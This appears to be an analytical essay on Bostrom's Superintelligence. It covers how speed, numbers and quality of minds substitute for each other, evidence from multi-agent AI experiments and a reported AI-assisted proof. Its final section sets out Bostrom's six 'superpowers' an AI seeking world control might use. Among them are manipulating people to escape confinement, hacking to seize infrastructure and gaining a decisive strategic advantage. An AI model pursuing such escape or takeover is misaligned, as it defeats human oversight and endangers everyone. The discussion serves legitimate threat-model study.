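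The premise is plausible for a system with plenty of time, money and equipment. It is less plausible for a brilliant program on a single computer that its owners may soon switch off. Handing a problem over also works only if the new mind does what its builder wants, and much of Bostrom's book is about how hard it would be for humans to ensure that. If ten thousand AI agents built a cleverer mind that pursued its own goals, its achievements would not be within the agents' reach in any sense useful to them.

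If the three forms do have equal indirect reach, though, Bostrom points out that present-day humanity has the same reach, provided that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. Systems with equal indirect reach can therefore take very different amounts of time to do the same thing. A town without a hospital could build one, so its indirect reach in medicine equals that of a town that already has one, but the two towns are not equivalent in practice for someone having a heart attack tonight.

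Bostrom therefore adds that any form of superintelligence could create the others more rapidly than we could create any of them from our present starting point. The practical implications depend mostly on this claim, and he offers no separate argument for it at that point. It sounds obvious partly because a superintelligence could exist only in a world where somebody had found out how to build one, a head start its makers would share. The fairer question is whether it would reach the other forms much sooner than its makers would, and for large groups and fast minds we can at least do the arithmetic.

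### Returns to numbers

Economists who study growth use an exponent, λ (lambda), to describe how research output changes as more people do research. If one mind produces one unit of output a year, N minds working in parallel produce N^λ units, so λ measures the *returns to numbers*. When λ is 1, doubling the number of minds doubles the output. When λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many minds to double the output. Charles Jones used this exponent in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to account for researchers duplicating one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

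Small differences in λ become huge when N is large:

| λ | Output of 10,000 copies, relative to one | Output of a million times the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 10 | about 32 |

If λ = 0.5, MegaEarth, Bostrom's planet with a million times our population, would do research 1,000 times as fast as Earth and get through a century of our research in about five weeks. A company that paid to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would get only 100 times as much work as one copy would do, although this might still be worthwhile if the copies were cheap.

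The best-known evidence on research productivity, which bears on how large λ is in practice, comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the United States economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. They also found that it had declined in medicine and in research on crop yields.

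Those figures don't prove that λ is low, because output per researcher may also fall if the remaining ideas are harder to find, even when researchers don't get in one another's way. Jones's model includes both effects. The number of new ideas each year is proportional to N^λ × A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas already found and a lower φ (phi) means that past discoveries make new ones harder. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Historical data on those two growth rates can therefore reveal λ/(1 − φ) but not λ itself.

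Suppose the stock of ideas has been growing half as fast as the number of researchers. That fits λ = 1 and φ = −1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work but ideas get much harder to find. It fits λ = 0.5 and φ = 0 equally well, meaning that there is heavy duplication but ideas stay as easy to find as ever. These two explanations of the same history give different forecasts if we add 10,000 copies of every researcher. Under the first, research immediately speeds up 10,000-fold, then slows as the easier ideas run out. Under the second, it speeds up 100-fold. To make their measurement possible, Bloom and his colleagues in effect assume that λ is 1 in their main calculations, which attributes the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find.

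People on the reading group's page *Superintelligence 5* debated the same two explanations. One commenter had counted significant advances in four published lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists had probably risen. If so, adding scientists today would accomplish almost nothing, which amounts to a λ near zero. The commenter attributed this to limited attention, since researchers in a field can read only so many papers, however many are published. Someone who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy experiments had already been done. The first measurements, which won a Nobel Prize, had needed a flake of graphene and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking large, perfectly clean sheets of different materials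 without letting them short-circuit.

The graphene researcher also asked whether anyone believed science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. I suspect hardly anyone would, including the commenter who did the counting but had not published the data. So λ is probably well above zero for science in general. It could still be close to zero for the few discoveries that make lists of great advances, because such lists have limited room.

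Whether speed, numbers and quality can replace one another depends partly on which explanation is right. If ideas are getting harder to find, every form of superintelligence would slow down, since fast minds and clever ones also have to work on the harder ideas that remain. If duplication explains most of the decline in research productivity, only adding more minds becomes less effective, and a thousand minds would get much less research done than one mind running a thousand times faster.

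No one has data on what happens when the number of researchers rises a million-fold, so applying any historical λ to MegaEarth is a long extrapolation. λ can also differ between kinds of work. It can exceed 1 when a job needs several people, as when two people move a piano that neither could lift alone. It is close to zero for looking up a single fact on the internet. Grace, who ran the reading group, used this example to compare numbers with speed. Someone who worked ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

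### Speed and waiting

Grace suspected that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, and at least as well, because it would not have to coordinate anyone. A mind running 10,000 times faster than normal could do the work of 10,000 people by taking each job in turn. The only advantage of groups she could think of was their members' varied knowledge and approaches, and she answered that a fast mind could use different approaches at different times. But it can do so only if it has different approaches to use, and a person who tries to think like 10,000 other people will mostly keep thinking like themselves, even with plenty of time.

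But a fast mind would still have to wait for much of the outside world, and Amdahl's law can be used to calculate how much that waiting limits its overall speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, drew attention to the law in 1967. Under this law, if a fraction w of a job cannot be accelerated and the rest runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster.

Suppose a project takes a human scientist ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for cells to grow. A mind 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours but would still wait a year for the cells, so it would complete the project just under ten times faster. A mind a million times faster than the scientist would save only about another eight hours. If waiting took up only 1% of the ten years, the mind 10,000 times faster would complete the project about 99 times faster. For it to finish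 5,000 times faster, half its speed advantage, the ten years could include no more than about nine hours of waiting.

A fast mind could reduce the share of time spent waiting by running many experiments at once, choosing them more carefully, or replacing some of them with simulations. It could also work on other projects while it waited, and so might finish many in a year even though each one took a year. But it could not cut the waiting to nine hours in ten years unless the work hardly involved the physical world. Speed should be worth most in fields such as mathematics and programming, and least where people have to grow crops, build factories or wait for a court to rule.

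Amdahl's law, which he formulated for computers with many processors, limits the gain from numbers as well as the gain from speed. If a tenth of a job has to be done one step after another, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times faster. A fast mind can get through those steps easily, including long chains of reasoning that a larger group can't hurry, but it still has to wait for the cells. A large group can tend many dishes of them at once. So neither speed nor numbers can fully replace the other, and which is the better substitute depends on what is slowing the work.

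Some made-up figures can illustrate Bostrom's claim about rates. Suppose that humans would need 20 years to build a quality superintelligence, including two spent waiting for chip factories and test runs. A speed superintelligence that could not shorten those waits would need a little over two years. It would get there sooner than we would, as Bostrom says. But in the meantime it would lack the abilities it was trying to build, and if a rival already had them, the delay could decide the outcome. Any realistic figures would leave some delay, during which the three forms would not be interchangeable.

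### Problems that may need quality

Bostrom is more cautious about direct reach, and thinks the three forms may have no definite ordering (p. 58). How much each could do depends on how fast, numerous or clever it is. But he says that "in some vague sense" the quality form would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two.

Bostrom asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could have produced a masterpiece equal to Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He expects that some intellectual problems would likewise be beyond any number of unimproved humans, and perhaps even beyond a very fast mind. These would tend to be tangled problems that "do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps", so nobody could solve them piece by piece. He suggests that they may include some kinds of art, strategy and scientific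 breakthrough. He also speculates that philosophy makes slow progress because human brains are unsuited to it, and that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs.

An office building full of literary hacks may do better than Bostrom implies. Suppose each hack has one chance in a thousand of writing a great novel. A thousand hacks will produce at least one about 63% of the time, and 10,000 will almost certainly do so, though somebody would still have to read the manuscripts and recognise a great one. If each hack's chance is one in a trillion trillion, even millions of hacks would almost certainly fail. So numbers can replace quality on a single hard problem when an ordinary attempt has a small but real chance of success and checking an attempt is much easier than making one.

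This makes Bostrom's claim hard to test. If people have tried and failed to solve a problem for a century, it may need a better kind of mind or ten times as many attempts. If a machine solved the problem, knowing how it found the solution could tell us which was needed.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was until recently the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to settle it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, using far less computing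 material than that.

He released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

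The proof is a good test because mathematics involves almost no waiting for the outside world and computers can check an answer easily. Speed and numbers should help most under those conditions. The problem also seemed likely to need quality. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

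The use of Lean does not rule out that finding the proof required intelligence of higher quality. The proof consists almost entirely of steps that people can verify independently, which Bostrom's quality-only problems lack, but a proof whose steps are easy to check may still be hard to find in pieces. Someone inside a maze cannot tell whether a turn was right until much later, even though anyone who has the route out could check it in a moment.

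The proof's size attracted the most attention, but a huge Lean file can evidently contain an argument of quite ordinary length, so size alone is weak evidence for brute numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. In September, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Claude had needed 13 million lines to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans had written in 129 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems as the 17-million-line proof in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. It also has a more readable edition of 300,000 lines, so the factor of 220 depends partly on how compactly the code is written.

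Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Alpöge's announcement and describes his timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. Six weeks is a very short time for such a long argument. This favours speed as the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a clever mind that went straight to the right idea would also have finished early.

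Alpöge's own account gives the most support to quality. He had steered the work towards combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He singled out a moment when they were joining copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which would be a thousand links for numbers up to a million. He thought this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. But he says he has little mastery of the relevant part of number theory, so a specialist might have been less surprised.

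A collective may also deserve credit, although not a collective of copies. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided it for months. The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so a rival company's work also contributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No living person knows all of that well. A team of specialists might between them, but each would have had to realise that a colleague knew the missing piece. A single mind with that much breadth would do the work of a large and unusually well-coordinated department. If that is how Claude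 succeeded, one mind replaced many by knowing more rather than by thinking faster.

The closest comparison is an earlier failed attempt. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It could not, but in trying, it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that the model tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the checking to 60 other instances of Claude. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that he saw no way to get from these methods to the full hypothesis. The run produced 31 million tokens of text, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is the length of a couple of hundred books.

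In August, 650 attempts were not enough, and three months later Alpöge and Claude succeeded. A better model might have made the difference, but Claude also had an expert guiding it for weeks and OpenAI's new results to build on, and it may have used far more computing power. Because any of these might explain the success, we can't conclude that a better model did what more attempts could not.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could give an older model the same guidance, the same published results and the same number of tokens. If it failed no matter how many attempts it had, the newer model would have something that numbers cannot replace, at least for this problem. They could give the newer model a tenth as many parallel attempts and measure how much longer it took, which would estimate λ directly. They could also run it without Alpöge.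 To assess the role of speed, they could read the log of the work. If it shows a long chain of steps, each the natural next one for a competent number theorist, patient humans could have followed the same path over several decades, and Claude mainly saved them time.

New concepts are harder to count, and so far few people understand the argument well enough to try. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to take some time to digest. Rubinstein has begun that work with a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove outright, and it includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses. Mathematicians can then set those results aside and check whether the rest of the proof contains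 an idea they can use on other problems.

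## What teams of AI agents gain over single agents

We can't judge from one famous proof how much extra minds help in general. Researchers have also compared single AI agents with teams on the same, more ordinary tasks. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search. A team is several agents that divide the work or check one another's answers.

There are two ways to compare a team of AI agents with a single agent. In the first, each member gets as much computing power as the single agent had. A team of ten then has ten times the resources, so we should expect it to do better. In the second, the members share the amount the single agent had, which tests whether the same computing power achieves more when divided among many agents. Only the first comparison bears directly on λ, the exponent for returns to numbers. But we need the second to tell whether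 a team gained from having many members or just from more thinking.

### Equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, keeping the prompts, tools and total reasoning budget the same. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a final step simply joined their answers. In the others, a lead agent directed the rest, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined these two methods. Across six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations.

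| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that average depends heavily on which tasks were chosen. The agents' logs contain a likely explanation for why the results differ so much. On a finance question, one agent could read the news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent took the sources in turn and covered too few of them. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall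 by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the messages between agents took up tokens that they could have used for reasoning.

Teams thus seem to gain on divisible tasks and lose on sequential ones, as Bostrom's account of collectives would suggest. But this conclusion depends mostly on two of the six sets of tasks. Kim and colleagues also describe software engineering as divisible, yet every kind of team did slightly worse at it than a single agent. They explain this by a second pattern, in which extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since a team then has less room to improve, and the threshold fitted 15 of the 16 cases they checked in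 the software and command-line tasks.

The statistical support for that second pattern is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After correction for having only six sets of tasks, the tendency of extra agents to help less where single agents do well was no longer a confirmed effect. The main result to survive was, unsurprisingly, that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

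There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that dividing a fixed budget among agents helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that an agent's message to another agent is a summary of the information the first agent had. If C is that information, M is the message and Y is the right answer, then I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The second agent therefore can't learn more about the right answer from the message than the original information contained.

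One comparison of single agents and teams used questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. With 500 tokens for reasoning, the single agent got 39.0% right on average, and the best kind of team got 38.0%. Teams did better on average with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for either to reason properly.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes good use of all the information it has, and it doesn't cover teams whose members bring in evidence that the single agent never saw. The finance results don't contradict the theorem, because three agents reading three sets of documents may have more to report than one agent that never got past the first set.

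### Long tasks and fresh starts

Language models often use long texts less effectively than short ones. Anchan and Sen (2026) present a simple model of the consequences in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In this model, a task is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. A single agent carries everything it has done so far, so its error rate rises as it goes. A team passes the task to a new agent every few steps. The new agent starts with a short summary and a low error rate, but the summary may leave out something important.

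In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of getting a transaction wrong is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th, and each handover to another agent adds a risk of about 2%. Splitting ten transactions between two agents barely helps, raising the chance of getting them all right from 84% to 85%. With a hundred transactions, one agent would get them all right about once in 50,000 attempts, while a relay of twenty agents would do so about once in six.

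Those figures are invented, but the researchers also ran a real test. They measured how much accuracy one model lost as its text grew and how much it lost at a handover. From this they predicted that a relay of agents would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. It did at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen also describe an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Meyerson's team split a version that takes a million moves into single moves, had agents vote on each one, and finished without an error.

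These are large gains on sequential work, where Kim's teams did worst, but it is less clear that they come from having many minds. Hospitals change nurses every shift because nurses get tired, and a nurse who never tired could stay on and avoid handover mistakes. A single agent can also summarize its work and clear the rest from its working memory, as a system cited by Anchan and Sen does. If future models stay accurate over longer texts, this advantage of teams will shrink.

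### Bigger budgets and bigger projects

AI companies' reports of successful teams mostly come from work where the team could use more computation than a single agent would. *How we built our multi agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a research assistant in which Claude Opus 4 directs several agents running a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, the team beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

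The same post says such teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On a related test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed much of the gap, at least until its notes grew long enough to cause mistakes.

In an even larger project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks without a lead agent and produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens, nearly 30,000 times the average reasoning budget in Kim's experiments, so the carefully controlled comparisons concern very small jobs.

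Each agent claimed a job by putting a file in a shared folder. This worked well at first, because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Carlini could also give some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design. Then the agents tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, which is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

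Carlini got them moving again by changing the task. He had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to Claude's compiler. The agents then met different bugs in different files. The team and the project hadn't changed, but a person had found a way to split the work. Good divisions of labour seem to be valuable and hard to automate. Anchan and Sen report results from Jwalapuram and colleagues, who tested six automated methods of organising agents. Asking one model several times and taking the most common answer beat them in almost every case. But a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5.

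Carlini did not test one agent working alone for comparison. At the same pace, one agent would have needed about 32 weeks to complete as many sessions. The team wasted some sessions on duplicate fixes, so it saved less time than this suggests, but probably still a lot. Comparisons that count only tokens leave out this saving.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, has had hundreds of agents work on a single codebase for weeks. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of the company's findings, when all the agents had the same role, 20 of them got through only as much work as two or three, because they kept waiting for one another to release files. Without a hierarchy, agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. Cursor had more success when it divided the agents into planners, workers and judges, but it writes that coordination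 "remains a hard problem". Fortune (2026) described this arrangement in its report on a web browser the agents had built.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a book by Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's tests on web applications, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew. Eight agents may therefore be a sensible team for someone in a hurry, but a smaller team would probably be cheaper.

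### Copies that make the same mistakes

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams that merely joined their answers together made 4.6% more. Checking therefore helps to some extent even when all the agents run on the same model. How much it can help depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective group size, the number of fully independent members who would be worth as much as the actual ones:

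N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the actual number of agents, N_eff is the number of independent agents they are equivalent to, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, thirty agents are equivalent to thirty independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, they are equivalent to about 1.4, and so are thirty million, because adding agents cannot raise N_eff above 1/ρ.

Real correlations can be that high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated prediction market with 5 to 40 agents running on one model. Their correlation was about 0.70. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% regardless of the number of agents, no better than a single agent's. The similarity came mainly from preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards the kinds of answers people prefer.

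Letting agents communicate can make their answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to thirty copies of a small model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. Regardless of the number of copies, their answers were at most as varied as those of about 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical word problems. When thirty copies each saw only their own earlier answer, their answers to the word problems were as varied as those of about 6 independent agents.

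Thirty agents that all give the right answer have an effective size of 1 on this measure, so a low effective size doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. The researchers therefore also measured whether the copies tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, and found a limit there too. Rechecking its own answer raised a copy's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while reading the others' answers changed it by at most about 3. So most of the apparent benefit of debate came from rechecking, which a single agent can do by itself.

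As expected, teams that mix different models do better on question-answering tests. Mixing two model families in the prediction market raised the effective size from 1.4 to about 2.3. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two varied agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. Just telling agents to play different characters also helped somewhat. On a set of science questions, four voters with different characters got 85.7% right, while sixteen with the same character got 84.9%.

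Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams on web research. A weaker model makes more mistakes than a strong one, as well as different ones. Teams under a lead agent scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower when they mixed models than when all the agents ran on the strong model, and debating teams gained only about 2 points from mixing.

### Whether the copies behave like a clan

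Bostrom expected his copy clan of near-identical programs to avoid conflicts over goals. The coding projects fit this expectation in one respect, because none of these reports attributes the failures to agents competing for credit or pay. But the failures resemble common ones in offices, where people overwrite each other's files, wait for a colleague who has forgotten to release a document, and leave the hardest job for somebody else. Managers often blame such behaviour on bad incentives. Agents evidently do some of the same things without any conflict of interest, perhaps because each one takes the next obvious step and nobody has made it responsible for the whole project.

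Liu (2026) makes a similar point in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, which compares agent teams with human organisations. Agents do not defend their status or form factions, but they lose information when they pass work on, treat compressed summaries as authoritative, repeat one another's errors and reach a consensus without independent evidence.

Identical copies also tend to duplicate work, so when Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to do alignment research, it gave each one a slightly different starting point. A human research group can't reassign its members' interests so easily. Bostrom may therefore be right that copies are easier to organise than people, but none of these experiments compares the two or tests what happens to the copies' goals when they work apart for months.

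### What makes human groups effective

Human groups have more trouble agreeing on a goal, but their members are also more varied. Evans and colleagues cite *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley and colleagues, which seemed to show that groups have an intelligence of their own. Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. That factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

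Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no clear effect. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the evidence for the factor and argued that it did not support a single general ability of groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), which covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

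The larger analysis, some of whose authors originally proposed the factor, still deserves more weight than results from 312 people. The dispute has limited bearing on the question of group size, because it concerns why some small groups do better than others. We can know that a team of four works together very well without knowing what a five-thousandth member would add.

### What adding copies adds

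None of the experiments on AI teams was designed to measure λ. When a team and a single agent had equal budgets, each team member had less to think with than the single agent, so the members were not really additional minds. Test scores also don't measure amounts of output, so a rise from 35% to 63% does not correspond to a fixed multiple of the work done.

The coding projects come closer. If 20 agents at Cursor did the work of two or three, λ was between about 0.23 and 0.37. Carlini's sixteen agents presumably had a λ near 1 while they were passing separate tests, near 0 when they all hit the same bug in the kernel, and well above 0 again once he had split the task. So even for the same model, λ depends on the work and on how well somebody has organised it, and it can change within a fortnight.

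In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large human organisations. They calculate that if the last decade's trends in hardware, spending and software continued for another ten years, people could run ten billion instances of today's AI for each one they can run now. If output grows as the number of copies raised to the power λ, ten billion copies would produce 100,000 times as much as one when λ is 0.5, and about 316 times as much when λ is 0.25. If the copies all voted on one question with a correlation of 0.7, they would be equivalent to 1.4 independent voters.

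Genewein and colleagues leave open how much the obstacles along each route will matter. The experiments can't settle this either, because the simulated markets stopped at 40 agents and Kim's teams at nine, and newer models may coordinate better. But the three results differ so much that it makes little sense to discuss what ten billion copies could do without naming the task. A company with ten thousand unrelated bugs to fix would gain a great deal from ten thousand copies. But if it has one strategic decision to make and the model misjudges it because of how it was trained, extra copies will mostly add confidence in the wrong decision.

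The compiler project also suggests that adding copies may not substitute for a better model. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Its successor's compiler could compile Linux, but new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini concluded that he had nearly reached the limits of that model too. He does not report trying a much larger team of either model. Running 64 copies of the older model, for perhaps $80,000, would have directly tested whether more copies could match the newer one.

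## The six superpowers and the claim that one leads to the rest

Bostrom's second list consists of tasks rather than kinds of mind. In his chapter on cognitive superpowers, he asks whether a digital agent that wanted to take control of the world could do so (p. 91). He needs a way to describe what the agent can do, and he first explains why a test score would not help.

We can use IQ scores to predict how people will do because researchers have compared many people's scores with what those people went on to do. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. But Bostrom thinks that if we learned a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do (p. 93). It might not even match an ordinary adult in general intelligence, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve test puzzles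 superbly and do little else. He expects newer tests designed for machines to have the same defect for his purposes, since nobody knows what a superhuman score on them would mean in practice.

He therefore lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking power and says that a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower. The table below puts his list (p. 94) in plainer words and adds a last column that is not his.

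| Superpower | Task | Skills | Strategic use | Needed from outside the mind (added to Bostrom's table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make a cognitive system, including oneself, more capable | Programming AI, improving minds, improving how groups form beliefs | Raise its own intelligence | Computing hardware, data, freedom to change its own code |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Achieve long-term aims and overcome intelligent opponents | Accurate information and the means to carry out a plan |
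| Social manipulation | Get people to do what one wants | Understanding people and societies, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement, steer states and organisations | Contact with people who have something to offer, and their trust |
| Hacking | Break into computer systems | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escape confinement; take computers, money, infrastructure or military robots | A network connection and weak defences |
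| Technology research | Invent advanced technologies | Designing and modelling them, and planning the route to them | Build weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft | Laboratories, materials and time for experiments |
| Economic productivity | Do intellectual work that has economic value | Whatever skills the work requires | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware | Customers, a way to receive payment, and often capital |

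Bostrom recognises some of these outside needs. He writes in an endnote that a superintelligence's lead in technology research may depend on its access to equipment, to the extent that clever design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments (p. 277). Some needs are also harder to meet than others. A network connection costs very little, but a laboratory may take years to build, and a general who has never heard of the AI has no reason to trust it.

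Bostrom chose the tasks for their strategic value, so an agent that excelled at them would unsurprisingly be powerful. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Ernest Davis's review of the book, defends this choice on the grounds that Bostrom cares about intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that any other kinds of intelligence presumably matter less for safety. This is a sensible way to choose what to worry about, but it leaves open whether the six abilities would arrive together.

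### How much better than everyone else

Whether an agent has a superpower depends on how capable everyone else is. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, its abilities must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation (p. 104). For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, Bostrom compares the agent with its rivals, the people it wants to influence, and computer security experts, respectively. He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time.

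This follows easily where the agent has to surpass everyone else put together. It is less clear for hacking, since two AIs could both outclass every human security expert. Bostrom allows in an endnote that one might then say both have the superpower relative to humans (p. 279).

The standard for a superpower is very high. A program that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would be nowhere near having an economic superpower, because its earnings would still be only about a ten-thousandth of the world economy, as Bostrom points out (p. 277). An agent can also lose a superpower without getting any worse, if its rivals catch up.

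*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to competition between states. A *decisive strategic advantage* means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Very advanced AI might give its owner such an advantage over rivals that have today's AI, but it might not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. The leader might need a lead large and sudden enough to undermine its opponents' nuclear deterrents. Two countries could therefore both have AI capable of extraordinary research without either having a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

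### Four claims that join the list

Bostrom says that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, and that building a machine with any one of them appears to be as hard as building general intelligence. He also says that a system with intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five, and that a good enough strategist could acquire the rest too, perhaps with the help of social manipulation.

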